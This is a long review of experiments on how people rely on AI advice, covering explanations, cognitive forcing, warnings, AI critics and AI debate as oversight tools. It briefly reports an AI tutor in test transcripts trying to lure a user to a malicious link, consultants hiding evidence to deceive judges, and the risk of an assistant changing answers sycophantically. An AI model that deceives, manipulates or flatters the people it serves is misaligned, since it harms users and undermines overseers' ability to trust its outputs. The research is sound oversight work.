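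The catch rate can be calculated from the accuracy and agreement figures because each application had only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong verdict meant giving the right answer. Correct verdicts affect both figures equally, so agreement minus accuracy is the share of decisions in which people accepted a wrong verdict minus the share in which they caught one. In the LLM group, this difference was 26 points. Wrong verdicts made up 30% of decisions, so people must have accepted a wrong verdict in 28% of decisions and caught one in 2%, a catch rate of about 7%. The same calculation gives 30% for people who saw only the verdict and 13% to 15% for the other three groups.

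He and colleagues added the LLM agent group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. Its RSR was significantly lower than the dashboard group's, but not significantly lower than the scripted-chat groups'. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that explanations made people give up right answers, but weaker evidence that a more fluent conversation made this worse.

All the results on wrong advice also come from the same three applications. The AI was highly confident in its mistakes on two of them, so those mistakes may have been unusually hard to catch. Participants had the same eleven facts as the AI, so they couldn't add outside knowledge like the loan officer's knowledge of repayments abroad. An explanation could help them only by showing that the AI had weighed those facts badly.

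The questions people asked the agent may also have mattered. The 61 participants sent it 1,946 messages, about three for each application. Around 40% came from the suggested questions, and others were greetings or requests for an opinion, such as whether the agent thought the applicant was creditworthy. When the agent's job is to explain the first verdict, its opinion offers little independent evidence, even though it may sound like a second view of the case.

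### How trust can rise while discrimination falls

Explanations can make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. With the scripted chat, people switched to the AI's right answers more often (RAIR rose from 0.35 to 0.60), but they also abandoned their own right answers more often when the AI was wrong.

People who saw only the verdict rejected 30% of wrong verdicts and 24% of right ones, a gap of about 6 points. With the scripted chat, the gap was about 3 points. With the LLM agent, it reversed, as people rejected about 7% of wrong verdicts and 13% of right ones. He et al. did not test these gaps for significance, but there is no sign that any form of explanation helped people tell wrong verdicts from right ones.

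They suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works much better than they do. The term comes from the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who reported in 2002 that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips, lower after trying to explain how the devices worked. Reading a clear account of one AI prediction can leave users feeling that they know how the system works and when it will fail.

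He and colleagues did not measure the illusion directly, which would have required participants to rate their understanding, explain how the model reached its verdicts, and then rate their understanding again. But the LLM group's results fit the idea. Participants in that group rated the explanations about as useful as the other groups did, yet were significantly worse at naming the facts that the model had weighted most heavily. They did worse even though they asked for SHAP explanations, which rank those facts, more often than people using the scripted chats did.

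Trust explains only part of the result. The dashboard and scripted-chat groups rated the AI as significantly more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the verdict did. The LLM group did not, although it had the lowest RSR. The groups did not differ significantly on the other two trust measures, the AI's reliability and participants' overall trust in it. Among people who received explanations, those who found them more useful agreed with the AI more often and had lower RSR, but were not reliably more accurate.

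*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, gives a possible reason why explanations can both help and hinder people in rejecting wrong advice. In their online experiment, 200 people classified prices with help from an AI, and some also saw which inputs had influenced its recommendation. More transparent explanations were directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But transparency also made the AI seem more competent and led people to assign it more responsibility for the decision, and both of these were associated with more such switches. The researchers found no comparable effects on switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

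A loan officer might therefore read the explanation, notice a weak reason and reject the advice. Or the officer might assume the system is competent because it gave a detailed explanation, and defer to it. The experiment varied only whether people saw explanations, not how much they trusted the AI or held it responsible, so it gives weaker evidence that trust and responsibility caused the extra mistakes.

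### Finding the faults in a flawed model

Ten loan applications may be too few for people to learn where a model goes wrong. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people more help spotting a model's errors. Participants predicted a rental service's hourly bike hires from information such as the weather, season and time of day. They had help from a model that the researchers had deliberately weakened by training it on too little data. Some of its patterns were visibly odd, such as higher predicted demand in strong winds.

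All participants saw charts of how each input affected the model's predictions. Each prediction is the sum of these effects, so the charts describe the model faithfully. One group could also question an LLM-based assistant about the charts, while the other had fixed written answers to common questions. Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each. They then made predictions on new cases without feedback, the assistant or the written answers, and answered questions about the model.

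| Measure | With conversation | With fixed written answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges where the model was badly wrong, share identified | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.17 by guessing |
| Questions about how the model works, share right | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |

Participants in both groups beat the model. Their average error was about 18% smaller, and a difference this consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with 42 people. People can therefore improve on a flawed model when its mistakes conflict with common sense and they have had feedback on its performance. The experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed, because it had no group without them. Participants could have corrected some predictions without studying the charts, just by knowing that few people cycle in very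 strong wind.

The comparison between the two groups is much less informative. From the reported statistics, the true difference in error identification could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 points in favour of the written answers to about 13 points in favour of conversation. The study therefore found no evidence that conversation helps, but it doesn't rule out a worthwhile improvement. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, because the observed difference is small. But in a sample of 42, the observed difference may differ considerably from the true one.

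The study also provides limited evidence about dialogue during a decision, because participants lost access to the assistant before making the predictions that counted. It instead measured what they had learned from the assistant. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that many participants may have learned little because they used it little. They plan a larger experiment that will include people with no assistance and a more realistic error rate.

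### Explanations that make all advice more convincing

He and colleagues' results resemble a finding from before chat assistants were common. By 2020, researchers had reported many experiments in which explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one, people identified fake reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone identified them 87% of the time. When the AI was that much better, people could become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often.

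Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law-school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation was either a review with the words or sentences supporting the AI's answer highlighted, or a short written argument for the law-school questions.

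People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when the words behind its answer were also highlighted. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Highlighting can mislead even when nothing highlighted is false. For example, if a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, a reader who sees the praise highlighted may not read to the end.

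On reviews, explanations written by a person worked no better than those generated by software. The researchers also tried showing the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people agree with the AI less on those reviews, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. In each set, the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews it was least confident about, so making people doubt it more on all 25 was bound to lead them to reject some correct answers.

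The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned the right answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes may have taught people to rely on the AI less.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case for explanations. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people may have little reason to read it. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem themselves.

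They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In an exploratory analysis, it also made people more accurate in the largest mazes. Solving a maze of that size without help takes much more effort than following a marked route and looking for a broken wall. Other studies in the series varied how hard the explanation was to follow, for example by giving the route as a list of directions. People overrelied less when explanations were easier to check, and when a right answer earned them more money.

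These results contradict the idea that explanations inevitably make people less critical. But a person could verify the maze answers from the explanation and the maze alone, because a valid route proves that the exit is right and a route through a wall is plainly invalid. Most loan explanations don't allow this kind of check. For example, "The missing credit history mattered most" may be an accurate account of a wrong prediction, but nothing in it shows that the prediction is wrong.

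The mazes also contained no hidden assumptions. In the van example, showing the working would make the arithmetic easier to check, but it would expose the mistake only if the working included the 10,000 km figure and the reader knew how far the bakery drives.

Written explanations from an LLM can be harder to check than a marked route, because a false statement may read as well as a true one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true, and compared help from an LLM with help from a search engine. The LLM gave a verdict on each claim and explained it, and participants relied on it too much when its explanation was wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that such explanations may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

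The participants in this experiment were checking facts, so the explanation took the place of the evidence they needed. Someone following a route through a maze can check it against the walls, but a fact-checker who reads only the LLM's explanation has no separate evidence to check it against. The LLM dates from 2023. Newer models may make fewer factual mistakes, but that would not make the remaining ones easier to recognise.

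### What 33 studies found on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people chose between set answers, and the outcome was the share of decisions they got right. Haag expressed effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much accuracy varied from person to person.

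| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself. Accuracy in He and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would have raised it by about one point. Even that may be an overestimate, because studies at high risk of bias reported larger benefits. Their average effect was 0.28, while the average in studies at low risk was 0.05, which was not significantly different from zero.

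The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations of which inputs mattered, 0.07 for explanations that showed similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag argues that the benefit depends on how well the explanation suits the task, which is consistent with the large difference between following a route through a maze and reading a chart about a loan. Results varied widely between studies, so a small average does not rule out larger benefits in particular settings.

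Haag analysed overall accuracy, not how people responded to wrong advice. Accuracy can rise slightly even when people catch a smaller share of the wrong advice, as the used-car experiment showed. The meta-analysis can't show how often this happened in the studies it combined.

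## Dialogue designs that make people check

A person can read an explanation and accept the advice without checking it, so designers have tried changing what people must do before they accept. Each design is meant to help meet at least one of the four conditions for catching an error: the person questions the output, the question concerns the part that is wrong, the reply differs from the one a correct output would get, and the person interprets the reply correctly and acts on it.

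### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing targets the first condition. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of carbohydrates saved and similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so a careful person could notice that something on the plate was missing from the list.

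One study compared three designs, as a group, with designs that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the first, participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. A follow-up analysis found no significant differences among the three.

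| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient picked when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient picked | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient picked, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but they still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people without AI. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Per 100 meals, forcing gained about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. If the AI had been wrong only 10% of the time, the same changes would have gained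 about two and lost about four or five. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, and the drop in accuracy when the AI was right may be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. People who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. But average ratings for forcing and for showing the suggestion immediately differed significantly only on complexity. Forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped others to find the best replacement when the AI was wrong, but both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient to remove.

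Forcing can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. If a prompt appears before every decision, people may learn to dismiss it as automatically as they would click an approval button.

### Asking what the AI assumed

A forced pause gives people time to question the output but no guidance on what to ask. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that also direct people's questions to a particular part of the AI's work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. For each task, an AI supplied a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans each contained one planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

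Participants judged whether the work was ready, answered a prompt and judged it again. One prompt asked them to select a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed about the project to include that step. They could choose from a list or write their own answer. Another prompt asked them to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. Some participants answered both prompts, while a control group just clicked "Proceed".

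The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Answering both prompts may have worked no better, or even worse. But participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their preferences would have been a poor guide to which prompt to use.

The result is encouraging for finding hidden assumptions, because the prompt works even if the person doesn't already suspect a particular one. In the van example, asking what the model assumed about the bakery could lead the owner to the mileage. But someone could name a harmless assumption instead, and because the prompt had no right or wrong answers, nothing would tell them they had missed the important one. A lower rate of overreliance also doesn't show whether people became more likely to reject sound plans.

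Partial explanations also leave work for the reader by withholding part of the AI's reasoning. Ghosh and colleagues write that earlier studies found less overreliance with partial explanations and with explanations that compare the chosen option with an alternative, in some cases without lower accuracy. Withholding helps most when the person knows the missing part. "Buying is cheaper if you drive less than a certain distance each year. How far do you drive?" would prompt the bakery's owner to mention the 40,000 km. Withholding a tax calculation that the owner can't do would make the advice harder to check.

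### Turning the reasoning into a question

An AI can also ask about a step in the argument instead of asserting it. In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive topics were logically valid. Some received the AI's verdict with a reason, some received the reason as a question, and others received no help. For the clinic, the AI might ask, "If recorded visits fell by 30%, does it follow that patients need the clinic less?"

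This design makes the person examine the inference, so it addresses the first two conditions. People who received questions were significantly better at recognising logically flawed statements than either of the other groups. But the AI in the experiment was always right, so the study shows that questions can help people reason with good guidance, not that they help people catch an AI's mistakes. A question based on a faulty analysis might direct attention to the wrong step, although it at least gives the person no verdict to copy.

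### Discussing points of disagreement

Shuai Ma and colleagues developed a more structured conversation in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), using graduate admissions as their example. The person gives an opinion on each aspect of an application and makes an overall decision. The assistant identifies where its assessment differs, and the two discuss those points. Either can then revise their view.

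Focusing on the disagreements is meant to lead the conversation to the error, and an AI that can update its suggestion may reply differently when it is wrong. The exploratory study suggested the design could improve accuracy and lead to more appropriate reliance on the AI. Stating an opinion on every aspect takes more work than accepting or rejecting one recommendation, so the method suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of routine ones.

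The design is weakest when the person and the AI make the same mistake, such as wrongly assuming the clinic's records are complete, because they have no disagreement to discuss. Letting the assistant revise its answer also creates a risk of sycophancy, since it could change the answer just to agree with the person.

### A devil's advocate in the group

In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues added an LLM devil's advocate to groups that were making decisions with an AI's recommendation. The devil's advocate argued against either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. It could discuss its objections with members in some groups but did not respond to members in others.

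A devil's advocate addresses the first condition by objecting even when everyone in the group agrees. Chiang and colleagues found some evidence that arguing against the AI's recommendation can help groups rely on it more appropriately. The advocate usually did not make the task feel much more demanding, and group members rated the interactive version as more collaborative and better in quality.

An advocate that objects to every recommendation gives no sign of which ones are wrong. The group has to judge that from the quality of the arguments, and an LLM can argue well against a sound recommendation. This may explain why the devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender* reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. The LLM facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested intervened more selectively, arguing for alternatives when a group agreed too quickly. Quick agreement is an imperfect sign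 of error, but using it to decide when to intervene avoids an argument over every decision.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which the system makes no recommendation. The person names the possibilities they are considering, and the system gives evidence for and against each. A loan officer could ask for evidence that an applicant will repay and evidence that they won't, then decide without seeing a recommendation. Miller's design has one system present both sides, unlike a debate in which two AIs argue for opposing answers.

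The officer has to weigh the evidence because there is no verdict to accept. This addresses the first condition. The design may also help with the fourth, since evidence against a possibility appears whether or not the officer thinks to ask for it.

Thao Le and colleagues tested a version of this design in 2024. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than when they saw either a recommendation or an explanation without one. Underreliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation. Bansal and colleagues had found that arguing for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve accuracy, but their participants could still see which answer the AI preferred.

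Removing the verdict does not remove errors in the evidence. If a model gives too much weight to a missing credit history, its list of evidence will also overstate the importance of that gap. The list will also omit the loans repaid abroad if nobody included them in the model's input.

### Two answers, or part of the question

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested two further designs with a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Their questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long texts, puzzles, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. They tested the designs on questions where the model had low confidence, because it was most likely to need human help with those.

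In one design, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Having to choose could prompt people to compare the answers instead of just accepting one. In the other, the model divided the question into subtasks and attempted each. Participants had to answer the subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 80%, and could correct its answers to the rest. The model then combined the results into a final answer. This design is meant to focus people's effort on the subtasks most likely to contain an error.

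The table shows how often the final answers were right on 122 test questions.

| Help given | AI right on its own (46 questions) | AI wrong on its own (76 questions) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Model's top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants adopted one of the suggestions 77% of the time when the main answer was right and 61% when it was wrong. They sometimes benefited even when the main answer was wrong, because the other suggestion could be right. However, they tended to favour whichever answer came first.

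Delegating subtasks did not produce this asymmetry, but it did not improve accuracy either. Accuracy was two points lower overall than in unassisted work, with no significant difference either when the AI was right or when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues say in their introduction that delegation improves human accuracy, which these figures contradict. They do report a significant gain for a combined system that chose between the AI's answer and the answer from delegation, but that isn't evidence that delegation itself helped people.

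The paper suggests that delegation avoided overreliance because participants did not see the model's answers. But it describes an interface that showed them the model's answer to each subtask. They had not seen only its answer to the whole question, because the model produced that afterwards. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for hiding an AI's answers.

Delegation's effect on accuracy depended heavily on the task. The accuracy of the majority answers rose from 45% to 55% on fact-finding and from 37.5% to 62.5% on long texts, but fell from 50% to 8% on advanced science questions and to zero on the deception transcripts. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the transcript into ten gardening subtasks, and none of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the participants'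 answers could not reveal the error.

Excluding the deception transcripts, individual accuracy was about 31% with delegation and 25% without help. Dividing up a question may therefore help when each part has an independent answer, as when looking up a chain of facts. But the comparison depends on excluding failures after the fact, and most task types had fewer than 20 questions.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

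A warning is much easier to add than any of these designs. It is meant to make people question the output more often, without indicating which outputs to question. In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all with the same 60/40 or 40/60 mix of colours.

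| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors on samples the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% |
| 3 (243 people online) | Same general warning | 32% |
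| 3 | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The "20% wrong" group made fewer errors on average than the "80% correct" group, but the difference was not significant. The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than people who read nothing about accuracy, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

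The general warning had a clear effect in Experiment 2, but no clear effect while people were using the AI in Experiment 3. The task was easy, with a 4% error rate without advice. Wrong advice raised that rate about eightfold, even among people who had read the warning.

All groups then classified more samples without AI. In Experiment 3, people who had been warned misclassified 15% of the relevant samples, compared with 24% for people who had received advice without a warning and 6% for people who had never had advice. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced the AI's lasting influence, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never had advice. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment gives only weak support for a lasting benefit.

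The warning did not clearly make people reject more good advice. In every group with AI help, people gave wrong answers on only about 1% to 2% of the samples that the AI had labelled correctly. They could see the evidence for themselves, so a warning gave them little reason to doubt a correct label. Vicente and Matute describe earlier work by Kim and Song in which telling people how accurate an AI was made them less likely to accept its recommendations, whether the message stressed its 80% accuracy or its 20% error rate. A general warning is most likely to reduce acceptance in this way when people can't easily check the answer.

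### Pointing to the doubtful answers

A cue that appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones can avoid this problem. Suppose 50 of an AI's 1,000 answers are wrong. If a general warning makes a reviewer reject an extra 10% of answers, right or wrong, the reviewer catches 5 more errors and loses 95 right answers. Now suppose a cue marks 35 of the wrong answers (70%) and 95 of the right ones (10%). Rejecting everything marked would still lose 95 right answers. But if the reviewer checks the 130 marked answers, instead of all 1,000, and judges 90% of them correctly, they catch about 32 errors and lose about 10 right answers.

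In *Know Your Mistakes*, Dey, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to assistants that handle tasks such as bookings. These assistants record what the user wants, such as a cheap hotel in the north of a city. The researchers added a classifier that predicts which details have come up in the conversation. If its prediction doesn't match the record, the assistant may have missed or invented a detail, and it can ask, "Did you want a hotel in the north?"

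In this design, the AI starts the check by asking about a specific detail, which addresses the first two conditions. The user also knows the right answer. In one test, letting the system correct the errors it detected raised the share of turns with a completely correct record from 67.13% to 70.51%, and asking for confirmation produced a similar gain.

Confirmation was therefore not clearly more accurate than automatic correction, and it would require an extra turn from the user. The tests used existing collections of dialogues, so they don't show how often a hurried customer would say "yes" without reading the question. And because the system tracks a fixed list of details, it can't ask about an assumption that isn't on the list.

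Any such cue works only if the system has some sign that it may be wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, showing the AI's confidence only when it was uncertain did no better than showing the explanation alone. In Xu and colleagues' study, on 191 questions from all eight sources, the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time. On the 306 deception transcripts, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. People and the AI often made different mistakes on those transcripts, so human judgement could have added the most there, but the AI's confidence was little help in deciding when to ask for it.

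A cue can also mark an important decision without giving advice. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players, who in some games saw the best move at critical moments and in others saw only an alert that the moment was critical. The recommended move helped more with the immediate decision, but players then made more mistakes on later moves without help. After an alert, they played better on later moves. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the alert alone, while weaker players got less. The chess AI was highly accurate, so the experiment shows that alerts can make people think, but not that they help people catch an AI's errors.

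### Which designs catch more errors at an acceptable cost

No design works reliably across tasks. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and classed the interventions' effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit in six.

Telling people that 20% of the advice was wrong, as Vicente and Matute did, had the best results on both measures, raising the catch rate from 71% to 87% with almost no increase in false overrides. However, people could do that task well alone. The general warning is less dependable, given its weak result in Experiment 3. Cognitive forcing also raised the catch rate by more than the estimated rise in false overrides, but under the break-even rule, that is enough only if the AI makes many mistakes.

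Presenting evidence without a recommendation is promising, since Le and colleagues found higher accuracy with only a small increase in underreliance. Asking what the AI assumed targets hidden assumptions most directly, and there is evidence that it reduces overreliance, but that evidence doesn't show how it affects people's use of good advice. The studies of AI-framed questions and chess alerts can't show whether those designs help people catch errors, because the AIs were always or nearly always right. Showing two answers mainly helped people accept good advice, and delegating subtasks did not reliably help them accept good advice or reject bad advice.

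Most of the designs that measurably helped people when the AI's advice was wrong gave them something to compare the advice with, such as a photograph of the meal or the cells in a tissue sample. A prompt to think is less likely to help a manager who has only the clinic's incomplete records and the model's account of them.

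## AI critics and debates between AI systems

When a person has nothing to compare an AI's advice with, a second AI might provide a comparison. It can raise questions the person would not think to ask, so the person doesn't have to suspect an error for it to be found. It also has no earlier answer of its own to defend, unlike a chatbot whose user disputes its answer.

Researchers have mainly tested AI critics, which read an answer and list its faults, and debates, in which two AIs or people argue for opposing answers before a judge who chooses between them. Both address the first two conditions for catching an error, because the challenge arrives without the person's help and can point to a particular fault. The person still has to work out whether the second AI is right.

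### Critics that list faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an LLM to criticise short summaries. Reviewers listed every fault they could find in a summary, alone or with eight suggestions from the model. The writers of some summaries had planted a flaw that was hard to detect.

Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The same writers judged whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid. About 73% were valid without help and 71% with it, while valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. They don't give a false override rate, which would require summaries known to be sound.

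The critic had to produce a criticism even when the answer was perfect. A separate score estimated whether the answer had any flaws, but a user who saw only the criticism could learn little from the fact that it existed. The models also seemed to detect some flaws that they did not describe, so a critique that mentions nothing serious is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and recorded them, so the researchers could check whether a review had found each one. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review, and could run the code and consult manuals.

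People working alone caught fewer of the inserted bugs than an ordinary version of ChatGPT, and far fewer than CriticGPT. People who started from CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, but their reviews contained fewer invented faults. Much of their contribution was filtering, since they deleted the critic's comments more often than they added their own.

Longer critiques covered more real problems but also contained more invented ones and more quibbles, and the researchers could adjust this balance. They also made the test harder for the AI by asking contractors to choose bugs that a critic missed at least once in three attempts. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases.

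McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could outperform their AI critic. They attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, but also to gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The experiment measured the quality of reviews, not decisions to accept or reject code. A programmer can often test an alleged bug by running the code, but a clinic manager who reads that "the records may be incomplete" has to ask someone else.

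### One round of consultancy and one of debate

Researchers test whether an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI or person argues for an assigned answer and a judge questions them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and whatever they chose to reveal.

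Suppose the question is why a ship's engineer disables the radio. The right answer is that he wants to stop the captain from revealing a colony's position, and the wrong one is that he wants to hide his own mistake. The example is invented, but the rules below come from the experiment.

In a round of consultancy, the judge begins by giving each answer a 50% chance. The consultant, who must defend the wrong answer, writes up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 of quotations that the software marks as genuine. The quotations describe the engineer's nervousness and leave out the conversation he overheard. The judge raises the wrong answer's chance to 70% and asks whether the engineer had any other motive. The consultant can respond with more signs of nervousness. The judge then decides whether to stop or ask for another round.

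In a debate, the judge starts from the same position, but two debaters, each with half the consultant's space, write opening statements without seeing each other's. One quotes the signs of nervousness and the other quotes the overheard conversation, so the judge learns of the conversation without having to suspect that it existed. The judge then revises their probabilities, comments or asks a question, and can accept a penalty for another round in which the debaters answer each other.

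Judges earned a score rather than a bonus for accuracy. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who assigned 80% to the right answer scored −0.32, and one who assigned 20% scored −2.32. A judge at 80% would need to reach about 83% to offset the deduction for one more round. The rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from continuing until they have seen most of the story.

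### Experiments with a hidden text

Michael and colleagues ran these exchanges with human debaters and consultants, many of them from a university debating team, and with GPT-4 in the same roles. All the judges were human. Khan, Hughes and colleagues later used GPT-4 Turbo in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They improved its performance by generating 16 versions of each argument and choosing the most persuasive.

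| Experiment | Who argued | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the consultant hid key evidence and the judge failed to draw it out. Judges had much less need to draw out evidence themselves in debates, because the opponent could quote the missing passage. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

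In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. In a quarter, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A mistake could have several causes, and the percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each format. The comparison between formats was also imperfect, because consultancies started months after debates and some participants belonged to the research team.

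Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 was the debater, partly because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer but only 74% when it defended a right one. It also repeated quotations and often failed to answer its opponent. Debate regained its advantage with the stronger debaters in the 2024 experiment. Judges in that experiment answered 60% of questions correctly without any help, and both formats improved on that.

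In some of Khan and colleagues' debates, the human judge could ask questions after each round, while in others the judge only read a finished transcript. Judges were equally accurate in both formats. This result is important for people who expect dialogue itself to find errors, because the gain in these debates came from the second debater, and the judge's questions added nothing measurable. The second debater had read the story and knew what to dispute, while the judge had to guess which points to question.

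Judges' confidence was more useful in these debates than in the experiments where people consulted a single chatbot. When judges in Khan and colleagues' study read finished transcripts, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. A person could treat low confidence after such a debate as a reason to seek more evidence.

### When the adviser chooses its answer

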